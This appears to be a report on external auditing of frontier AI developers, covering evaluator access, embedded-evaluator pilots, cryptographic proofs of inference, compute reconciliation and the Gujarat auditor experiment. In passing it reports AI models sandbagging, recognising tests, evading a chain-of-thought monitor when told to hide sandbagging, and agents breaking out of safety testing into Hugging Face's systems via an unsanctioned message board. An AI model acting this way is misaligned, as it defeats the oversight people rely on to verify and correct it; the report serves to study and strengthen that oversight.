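*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and co-authors, argued that tests limited to sending prompts and reading the answers cannot support strong conclusions. A model accepts far more prompts than anyone could try, so good answers to a sample may be weak evidence about the rest. An evaluator who sees only text also cannot test the parts of a system separately. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards passed requests to an older model, for example, a low score could reflect the model, the safeguards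 or the switch between them. With access to the weights, an evaluator can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to cause a failure, which is much faster than guessing. Documents about a model's training can show where to look for problems. The paper also concluded that evaluators should state what access they had, because a clean result from a text-only audit is weaker evidence than the same result from an audit with more access.

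Evaluators who rely on text queries can also get scores that are too low because they run out of money or time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that computing costs and the pace of development were putting pressure on the people who test advanced models. An outsider who can afford fewer tokens per task than the developer will probably measure a lower score on long tasks, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the developer had exaggerated its results.

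Text queries reveal nothing about the other results the developer had to choose from, or about models it has not released.

### The final checkpoint before release

Developers often let selected evaluators test a model shortly before its release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers of GPT-5 received early checkpoints, and those working on biology and cybersecurity tried versions with and without safeguards. Comparing these versions lets evaluators distinguish what a model cannot do from what it refuses to do. Evaluators can also warn the developer before customers have the model, although some have had less than a week to test it.

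Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint comes too late. Some of the worst risks may arise during the developer's internal use of a model, long before release. Many also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and a test of the model alone cannot check them. A finished model may also show evaluation awareness, behaving well only when it recognizes a test.

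Apollo's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of safety testing and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Apollo points out that the problem arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it. The incident supports Apollo's argument, although Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator (an outside evaluator who works inside the developer, with access to some internal systems and staff).

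Capability scores also depend on when the model is tested. Suppose a model correctly answers 62% of a set of dangerous chemistry questions midway through training and 41% after safety training. An evaluator who receives only the final checkpoint sees 41% and cannot tell whether the model lost the knowledge or learned to withhold it.

### Raw reasoning, activations and weights

Deeper access to the same checkpoint can help answer that question. OpenAI let several evaluators of its earlier models read the raw chain of thought, and says this allowed them to identify sandbagging that might not otherwise have been visible. The method works best on models that write down what they are doing. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to hide its sandbagging, the model mostly evaded a monitor that read its reasoning.

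Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals because models can recognize when they are being tested. A model's activations can show this recognition even when its output does not mention it. For capability tests, permission to fine-tune is even more useful, because training on correct answers restored hidden performance better than any other method tried in the AI Security Institute's auditing game.

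Fine-tuning a large model takes equipment and expertise that few outside evaluators have. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what an attacker could achieve. It asked outside evaluators to review the method instead of repeating the work. They recommended improvements, and OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others. This kind of review can find flaws in the design of a test, but it is much weaker evidence that the developer ran the test as described, or ran it only once.

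Evaluators learn about only the version of a model that the developer gives them, however closely they inspect it. They don't see a stronger model that the developer uses internally.

### Unreleased models and training records

Leaving out the developer's strongest model damages a trend line more than any other omission. Evaluators with access to internal models can include it, but they must trust the developer about which one is strongest unless staff or computing records confirm it.

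Training records show how a single model changed. Apollo Research proposes "training-run assessments", in which a third party examines intermediate checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks during training, the rewards it received, and the developer's response to any warning signs. In the chemistry example, the records would show the fall from 62% to 41% and the training just before it. The evaluator could then check whether the final model still has the knowledge. Records might also expose exploration hacking, if a model stopped trying an approach that had worked for an earlier checkpoint.

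Training records can still omit capability tests that employees ran separately, and may not show why the developer published one result and not another.

### Staff, internal messages and the full list of tests

To detect selective disclosure, an evaluator needs a list of every test the developer ran and a way to check that the list is complete. A researcher may remember a benchmark that the team dropped after a bad result, and internal messages may show why the team dropped it. METR relied partly on staff interviews when it assessed Anthropic's pace.

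If the evaluator can see only some of the tests, it matters a great deal who picks them. Suppose a developer has run 40 evaluations and would like to hide four. An evaluator who examines 20 of them, selected at random, has a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the four:

1 − (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.95

If the developer selects the 20, the chance can be zero.

Even complete access to staff and records would leave some failures hidden. Employees cannot report an ability that the model has concealed from them, and a list of tests gives no information about capabilities that nobody tested. The evaluator also needs some assurance that the records are genuine.

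### Contracts that let the developer approve the report

Evaluators can publish what they see only if their contracts allow it. OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with evaluators in November 2025. The contracts required evaluators to get written approval before publishing, and OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The terms of the contracts were confidential, as were unreleased models and their outputs, including saved versions of a model that were not public when the evaluator wanted to publish. An evaluator who found that one of these intermediate versions outperformed the released model would therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to say so.

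Anthropic gave METR mostly documents at first. For a review in October 2025, METR (2025) received internal materials and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work. It saw five passages that the public version lacked, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. A reviewer can find weak arguments in documents and answers, but the developer has written them, and the reviewer may not know enough to ask about what is missing.

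### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a more ambitious exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its AI was improving. METR assessed the risk that AI agents would start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents at the companies could plausibly have done so on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop.

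The pilot assessed companies during a fixed period, from February 16 to March 16, instead of waiting for a model release. If such assessments were repeated regularly, a developer could not avoid scrutiny of a model by keeping it for internal use.

The companies could not veto the public report, but they could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and acknowledged that this judgment was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were redacted without notice to readers.

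A company could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, at any time before it approved the use of its information. This creates the same problem as unpublished drug trials. Suppose ten companies join such a pilot and five get bad findings. If three of those five silently withdraw, the report will show bad findings at two of seven companies, or 29%, instead of 50%. Readers of METR's report know that four companies stayed, but not whether any others left.

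METR also acknowledged that its dependence on good relationships with developers had influenced the design of the pilot and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It said it left out some unflattering claims because they were neither easy to defend nor important to its main conclusions, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These may have been reasonable concessions for a first attempt, but they make the report a poor source for judging which company is improving its AI fastest.

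### Employee-like access at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand a developer's systems as well as the developer does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace.

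Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that it gave up the right to veto METR's conclusions. This is a substantial change because a veto lets a developer suppress an unwelcome finding entirely, while a redaction right lets it remove only the information behind the finding.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published five days after the announcement, still followed the older terms. The three reviewers had begun work before the new arrangement, used only Anthropic's internal risk report, and had agreed that the company could veto or redact their review. Anthropic did neither, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments. Readers therefore cannot assume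 that two reports by the same evaluator on the same developer rest on similar access, even if they were published in the same month.

The October review was lightly researched and appeared in full. METR's November assessment of Anthropic's pace drew on far more internal evidence but reached readers heavily redacted. With deeper access, METR knew more of what Anthropic knew, but the difference between what METR and the public knew also grew.

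### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12, soon after Anthropic announced its plans. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) says the company wanted them to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing a risk adequately. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports each claim and whether staff followed the conditions. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

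Giving a developer time to fix a problem before the findings are published makes sense when an evaluator finds a security hole that criminals could use. A delay is harder to justify for problems with capability figures. If a developer has omitted its strongest model from a chart, waiting to publish protects nobody from attack, and the public relies on the wrong trend for longer.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internals.

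Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developer's control, whether tests can bring out this behavior, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI will provide selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints and relevant evaluation results.

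Apollo may talk to OpenAI employees, but with restrictions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

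The rule has a defensible purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. A tip is also still useful if it leads the evaluators to records that confirm it. But an employee who knows of an omitted test may hesitate to mention it if the employer will hear about the conversation first.

Transluce has a narrower assignment. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine some of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. They will get raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and access to a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

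The agreement prevents Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so someone outside the company's management will know about any problems with an unreleased model, but the public will not. If the internal-only model behaved worse on the tests than every released model, the public report could describe the released models accurately and still mislead readers about OpenAI's systems as a whole. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

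METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Mowshowitz quotes terms that let METR sample checkpoints, training attempts and monitoring records from the run and set its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire will use its tools to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

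| Arrangement | Duration | Deepest access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Four weeks in February and March 2026 | Strongest internal models, with raw reasoning | Redaction, and companies could leave silently |
| METR at Anthropic | From October 2026 | Employee-like access to internal tools | Some redactions, but no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected unreleased models, checkpoints and training records | Redaction, and restrictions on using what employees say |
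| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | At least one internal-only model, with raw reasoning | Redaction, and no results about internal-only models |

OpenAI says these first assessments focus on alignment (how its models behave) and safeguards (how well it controls them). The assessments could expose sandbagging, which is a form of deception. None of the four assignments is to check OpenAI's capability scores or measure its pace of progress, as METR did at Anthropic. Even if all four go well, outsiders will have little new evidence about which scores OpenAI has left unpublished.

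### Reporting the conditions of access

An evaluator can make restrictions less misleading by telling readers what it asked to see, what the developer refused, what the developer later removed from the report, and whether any of this affected the conclusions. Apollo calls the right to disclose this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its agreement.

METR published its approach to risk assessment on October 14, 2026. Under this approach, METR may disclose whether a developer has used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR used this right in the acceleration assessment three weeks later, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

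That assessment's table of the evidence METR could and could not discuss is more informative than the brief statements in some of METR's earlier reports. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Their report says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions other than what the text notes. Such a statement tells readers whether the evaluator thinks the missing evidence matters, but a table also shows them what kind of evidence is missing, so they can judge for themselves.

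If Transluce's staff ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot, the public report will also list each request, OpenAI's decision and the effect on the conclusions. A list of redactions alone would miss refused requests, because a developer has no need to redact evidence it never provided. For the same reason, it would have missed the check on computing power that Anthropic dropped midway.

A developer's refusal to share records is informative only if it doesn't refuse routinely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a set of records contains something damaging, and that the developer would refuse to share damaging records 90% of the time. If it would also refuse to share harmless records 60% of the time, a refusal raises the chance that the records are damaging only to 27%. If it would refuse to share harmless records 10% of the time, the chance rises to 69%. Developers with nothing to hide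 would therefore benefit from narrow, predictable rules about what they keep secret.

Transluce plans to describe its conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. If other evaluators use the same standard, readers can more easily compare reports and notice when a developer gives one evaluator worse terms than another. But evaluators can report only the refusal of things they thought to request, which is another reason for developers to give them the full list of tests at the start.

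### Arguments over how much to share

Developers have real reasons to keep some information from evaluators and the public. Anthropic says that some of it could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Thieves could also target any outsider with access. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a theft from an evaluator with access like an employee's could be much more serious.

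These reasons apply more strongly to some kinds of information than to others. A description of a new training method could help a rival copy it. An acceleration factor with an error range would show rivals that faster progress is possible, but not how to achieve it. A list of the benchmarks a developer ran, without the scores, would usually reveal even less. Developers could therefore publish much of what outsiders need to detect selective disclosure without giving away much that rivals could use.

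*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Cotra thinks developers' safety claims are often too vague to verify, so evaluators should act more like scientists and produce new evidence that others can interpret. Outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but would not have to accept their judgment on difficult questions. Publication would also help people tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that access needs to be combined with expertise and tests that others can repeat.

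The argument is strong where the evidence is ambiguous, as METR said much of Anthropic's was. If two competent researchers could read the same data differently, one researcher's verdict is a poor substitute for the data. But a rule that evaluators must publish everything they see would probably lead developers to show them less. Evaluators who get private access and publicly describe the redactions may reveal more than evaluators who publish everything but are shown little.

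The dispute over OpenAI's program is mostly about whether the company gave evaluators the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assignments were very narrow, that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack messages. Von Arx thought talking to employees was important because it shows evaluators what they have overlooked. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's commitment.

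OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a pilot, and both Apollo and Transluce have secured the right to explain their limits. But that lack does not explain why OpenAI delivered less in November than it promised in September. The field also has some guidance. One of OpenAI's own evaluators is using AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions but does not settle how much access an embedded evaluator should have. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which began a month before OpenAI announced its program, shows that a leading developer can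 offer broader access.

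## Technical proof of which model was tested and what was left out

Even an evaluator working inside a developer has to trust the developer about some things, such as which model is answering the evaluator's questions and whether the list of models provided is complete. Cryptography, secure chips and computing records can replace some of that trust with evidence that outsiders can check, though different tools support different claims.

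| Claim | Tool that can support it |
|---|---|
| This result came from this model | A published fingerprint of the model, plus a cryptographic proof for each answer |
| The developer ran the test as described | Secure hardware that signs a record of the whole test |
| The developer tested every checkpoint on its list | A public register, plus re-tests of a random sample |
| No unlisted model exists | A comparison of total chip use with declared training runs |

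### Committing to a model and a test plan

A cryptographic commitment fixes a developer's choices before anyone else can see them. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. To commit to an evaluation, a developer would:

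1. Calculate the hash of each checkpoint.
2. Write a test plan that names the benchmarks, prompts, tools, token budget, number of attempts and scoring rule, add a long random number, and hash the result. Without the random number, a rival could hash likely plans until one matched.
3. Publish the hashes in a dated public log before running any tests.
4. Run the tests, then publish the scores, the plan and the random number.

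Anyone can then hash the plan and compare it with the log. If each log entry also includes the hash of the entry before it, altering an old entry changes every later hash, and anyone who saved a recent hash can detect the change. Web browsers already use such public logs to help expose fake website certificates.

A dated commitment does not prove that the plan came before the results. A developer can run a quick test in secret, find the settings that give the score it wants, and then register them as its plan. An outside evaluator can prevent this by supplying part of the test, such as fresh questions, after the developer has committed. A developer could also register ten plans and reveal only one, but the other nine entries would stay in the log, and readers could treat them as skeptically as any other result they know is missing.

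Hashes might have helped when Meta entered a customized Llama 4 model on Arena and released a different one. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so if the leaderboard had listed a hash for each entry, anyone could have hashed the released file and seen that it did not match. But this would have worked only if Meta had supplied the hash of the model that was answering voters, and nobody could have confirmed that from the hash alone. When a developer keeps its weights secret, outsiders have no file to hash.

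### Proving where an answer came from

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to test scores. For each question x, the developer proves that it has weights W that turn x into the answer y and that match the published hash H(W). The question, the answer and the hash can be public while the weights stay secret.

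The developer first translates the model's operations into a long list of equations and generates two keys from them. It uses the larger key to make proofs, and anyone can use the smaller one to check them. After running a benchmark, it publishes the answers with their proofs. Readers check that every proof refers to the same hash, then count the correct answers. To keep the answers private, the developer can add a proof that covers the grading and reveals only the score, but this takes more computing, and someone still has to check the grading code.

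In 2024 the method was far too slow for large models. For a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters (weights), one proof took 2,781 seconds and required a 219-gigabyte key, although checking the proof took less than three seconds. Each token the model writes needs a separate proof, so proving a benchmark with 100,000 tokens of answers would have taken one machine almost nine years, though a developer could spread the work over many machines.

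### FlashProve

The computation needed for such proofs has since fallen sharply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system its researchers built with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that they tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Preparing a commitment to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A single H100, a widely used AI chip, then produces proofs at about 110 tokens a second. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

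*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about a minute for one request of that length, or nine seconds per request when it handles 24 at once. For a benchmark of 500 questions of 1,024 tokens each, generating the proofs would take about 78 minutes, and checking them one after another would take just over two hours. The proofs would fill 9.4 gigabytes.

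Generating proofs still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model. A developer could use less by saving a record of every answer and proving only the ones that an outsider picks later. South and colleagues suggest random challenges of this kind. At the lower figure, proving one answer in a hundred would add 72% to the GPU time for running the model, while proving them all would add 7,200%.

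Length is a harder limit. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) notes that FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request. That is enough for many multiple-choice questions but not for long agent tasks, such as the simulated cyberattack that no model completed with fewer than 30 million tokens. Without the cap, proving a run of that length at the current speed would take one H100 more than three days. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a rival system from a startup, Attestable, that handles about 16,000 tokens, but the startup labels its performance figures alpha results.

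Claude helped build FlashProve, a tool that may one day be used to check AI models. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the main security guarantees as computer-checked proofs. Pogorelec notes that the paper, the computer-checked protocol and the working code may still differ, and that people have to manually audit the software that generates the proofs.

FlashProve could settle some of the disputes about published scores. Evaluators of Claude Fable 5, for example, could have used it to tell which replies came from the older fallback model. They could also confirm that customers get the model they tested. But a valid proof does not show that an answer was the model's first, so a developer can ask the same question ten times and submit only the correct answer with its proof. To prevent this, the test plan has to fix in advance the random numbers that the model uses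 to choose its words, and the proof has to cover them.

Some methods take less computation but offer weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to a record of a calculation's intermediate steps, then reveals a random selection of them. On models including Llama 2 7B, this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds. A developer that falsified only a few steps would be more likely to escape this check than a full proof. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses compact fingerprints of a model's activations to detect changes to the model. The checker needs the weights to recalculate the activations, so the method is better suited to open models or to evaluators with deep access.

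FlashProve is a prototype that Anthropic called intermediate progress. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other developer plans to deploy it. However, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a meeting on verification, current methods can probably prove which version of a model is running.

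### Running the test inside secure hardware

A proof for each answer leaves much of the test unverified, including whether the developer used the agreed questions and graded the answers correctly. Secure hardware can cover the whole procedure by running it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. The chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement of exactly which software is running.

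*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses this technology to let a developer and an auditor run a test together without trusting each other. The developer sends its model and the auditor sends the questions and test code, all encrypted. The secure environment decrypts and hashes them, runs the test and releases a single score. It also signs a record linking the score to the hashes of the model, code and questions, and publishes it in a public log. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer cannot train its model on the questions because it never sees them.

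The prototype used Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to four bits per weight, on Amazon servers without GPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Most of the difference came from the lack of a GPU, since the secure environment only about doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of around five times on GPUs that support secure operation.

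| Method | Language model tested | Speed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues' proofs (2024) | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | A 219-gigabyte key |
| Attestable Audits (2025) | 8 billion parameters, compressed | 1.84 tokens a second | 48 times the price of an ordinary GPU |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion parameters, 17 billion active | 110 tokens a second | 72 to 94 times the GPU time |

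All three are research prototypes, although cloud companies already sell access to the kind of secure hardware that Schnabl and colleagues used.

Their results also show how a genuine record can understate a model's ability. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU inside the secure environment, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a GPU. The gap came from the compression and a difference in how much text the model could take in. The signed record would be accurate for the compressed version, but a reader who applied it to the full model would underestimate its score by 7.5 points. The design can certify that one file is a compressed version of another, but not that the two perform equally well.

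Anyone who relies on such a record has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found several ways to attack secure environments. Schnabl and colleagues also left aside attacks that only block communication. This exception matters for selective disclosure because a developer that controlled the connection might cut it whenever a score was bad. The environment could counter this by logging the start of every test before anyone knows the score, so an unfinished entry would reveal a missing result.

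### Re-testing a sample of checkpoints

If a developer has registered dozens of checkpoints, an outside evaluator can save money by re-testing only some of them. The developer must publish all its scores first, and the evaluator must then choose the sample at random. If the register lists N checkpoints, K of them have false scores, and the evaluator re-tests n, the chance of picking at least one with a false score is

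1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 40 checkpoints, four false scores and ten re-tests, this is

1 − C(36, 10) / C(40, 10) = 1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 70%

| Checkpoints re-tested, out of 40 | Chance of picking a false score if there is one | If there are four |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 43% |
| 10 | 25% | 70% |
| 20 | 50% | 95% |
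| 30 | 75% | 99.8% |

A developer hiding one powerful model has to falsify only one score, and ten re-tests would miss that score three times out of four. The evaluator should therefore always re-test the checkpoints that matter most, such as those trained with the most compute, and sample the rest.

An evaluator who picks a checkpoint with a false score may not recognize it, since a small difference between two scores may be due to chance. If re-testing a false score exposed it only half the time, the 70% in the example would fall to about 42%. Repeating the same questions with the same settings and random numbers would remove most of this noise.

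### Looking for unlisted models in computing records

A developer can pass every re-test by leaving its strongest model off the register. But the large amount of computing needed to train such a model is hard to hide completely. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a monitoring system with three parts. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory for an inspector to retrieve later. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove how they produced those weights. Someone would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of untracked chips.

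Shavit designed the system to help governments enforce rules on training, but similar records could test whether a register is complete. An inspector would add up all the operations that the developer's chips performed and subtract the ones the developer declared. If the meters recorded 10^27 operations and the declared training runs totaled 9 × 10^26, 10^26 operations would be unexplained.

That is enough for a substantial model. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

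6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

By this rule, 10^26 operations would train a model with 500 billion active parameters on about 33 trillion tokens. If each H100 performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, 32,000 of them would finish the training in about 90 days.

A gap of this size can also have innocent causes. The chips may have handled customer requests, generated training data, run evaluations or repeated work after a crash. The two totals may count different things. To save memory, developers often have chips recalculate intermediate results instead of storing them, which can raise the number of operations from six to eight per parameter per token. A developer that used the formula above would then declare 9 × 10^26 operations for a run that the meters recorded as 1.2 × 10^27. This would leave a quarter of the metered total unexplained, even though the developer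 had left nothing out.

An inspector could ask for the records of individual jobs and check them against snapshots of the model's weights. The weights change while a model trains but not while it serves customers, so two snapshots taken an hour apart can help show which it was doing. According to Razzaq, Anthropic suggests that regulators could also use FlashProve to confirm that chips are running models for users. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because much of its computing goes into generating attempts between weight updates.

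Reconciliation can reveal a large secret training run but not a small one. Fine-tuning the 500-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take about 3 × 10^21 operations, or 0.0003% of the metered total, far less than any realistic measurement error. A developer could therefore fine-tune dozens of private variants, as Meta did before releasing Llama 4, without leaving a noticeable gap. Saving an additional checkpoint during a declared run would leave no gap, because it requires no extra training.

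A developer could also get around the system with unmetered chips, by renting computing through another company or using an undeclared data center. Electricity records offer a partial check. At one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, the 90-day run would draw 32 megawatts and use about 70 gigawatt-hours. A power company would notice that demand at a new site, but the same demand might not stand out at a large data center with many other customers. Computing records also would not reveal a model that the developer had bought already trained.

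Shavit's proposed system would require new chip firmware and cooperation along the supply chain. A simpler version, in which an outside evaluator compares a developer's internal job records with its register, could start without new hardware, but the evaluator would depend on the developer for both.

### Valid proofs of misleading scores

A model can sandbag even when the developer can prove every detail of how a test was run. If the model deliberately answers 30 questions wrongly, a zero-knowledge proof will establish that the registered weights produced those answers, and secure hardware will sign the low score. Proof doesn't prevent weak elicitation either. A developer can commit to a token budget too small for the task, follow its plan exactly and prove that it did.

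Cryptography also cannot show that a benchmark measures the right ability. South and colleagues acknowledge that a verified result is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. Even a flawless proof of Model 2's small advance on Anthropic's general index would not have shown readers the model's much larger gain at research work.

Commitments can make tests for sandbagging more informative. An evaluator with permission to fine-tune a model can first check that the model's hash matches the one registered with the published score. If training on a few correct answers then raises the score sharply, the developer cannot explain the difference by saying that the evaluator received a different model.

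## Who appoints the evaluator, and what the law compels

Cryptography can prove how a developer ran a test, but somebody still has to choose the test, interpret the score and decide what to publish. If the developer picks the outside evaluator and can dismiss it, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. An experiment with pollution auditors in India measured how much this incentive can matter.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

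Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), four economists worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this system for 233 of 473 factories over two years:

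- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning the factory.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more.

The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of factories still under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often putting them just below it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories.

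Better auditors do not explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the result held when the researchers compared the same firm's reports under the two systems.

Gujarat already had rules against cheating. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their license for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

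The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, a factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor, and without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still get more work.

### What carries over to AI

A developer that publishes its own scores has more freedom than a Gujarat factory under the old system, which had to hire an outsider. The experiment also suggests that honest staff are not enough to make an evaluator reliable, because the same firms reported differently depending on who hired and paid them.

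Other features of the experiment are hard to reproduce in AI evaluation. Auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants with the same standard procedures, so a large difference between their readings was suspicious. But two competent AI evaluators can get different scores from the same model because they elicit its abilities differently. The researchers also had data from hundreds of factories, so they could see readings bunching just under the limit. A developer may have too few models near a capability threshold to reveal such a pattern.

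Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms. If only four organizations were qualified to test a developer's strongest models, random assignment would give the developer the same evaluator the following year a quarter of the time. It would still prevent the developer from choosing a lenient evaluator.

Better reports reduced pollution because the regulator could act on them, in serious cases by closing a factory or cutting off its electricity. An evaluator's finding that a developer has understated its progress has less effect if nobody has the power to act on it.

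Random assignment would not solve evaluation awareness either. Auditors in both groups scheduled their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls during the visit and switch them off afterward. Similarly, a model that recognizes a test can behave differently during it, even if the evaluator is independent.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. A cautious adaptation would have developers pay into a common fund, a public body assign the evaluators, and a different evaluator repeat a random sample of the tests.

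### Is METR independent enough?

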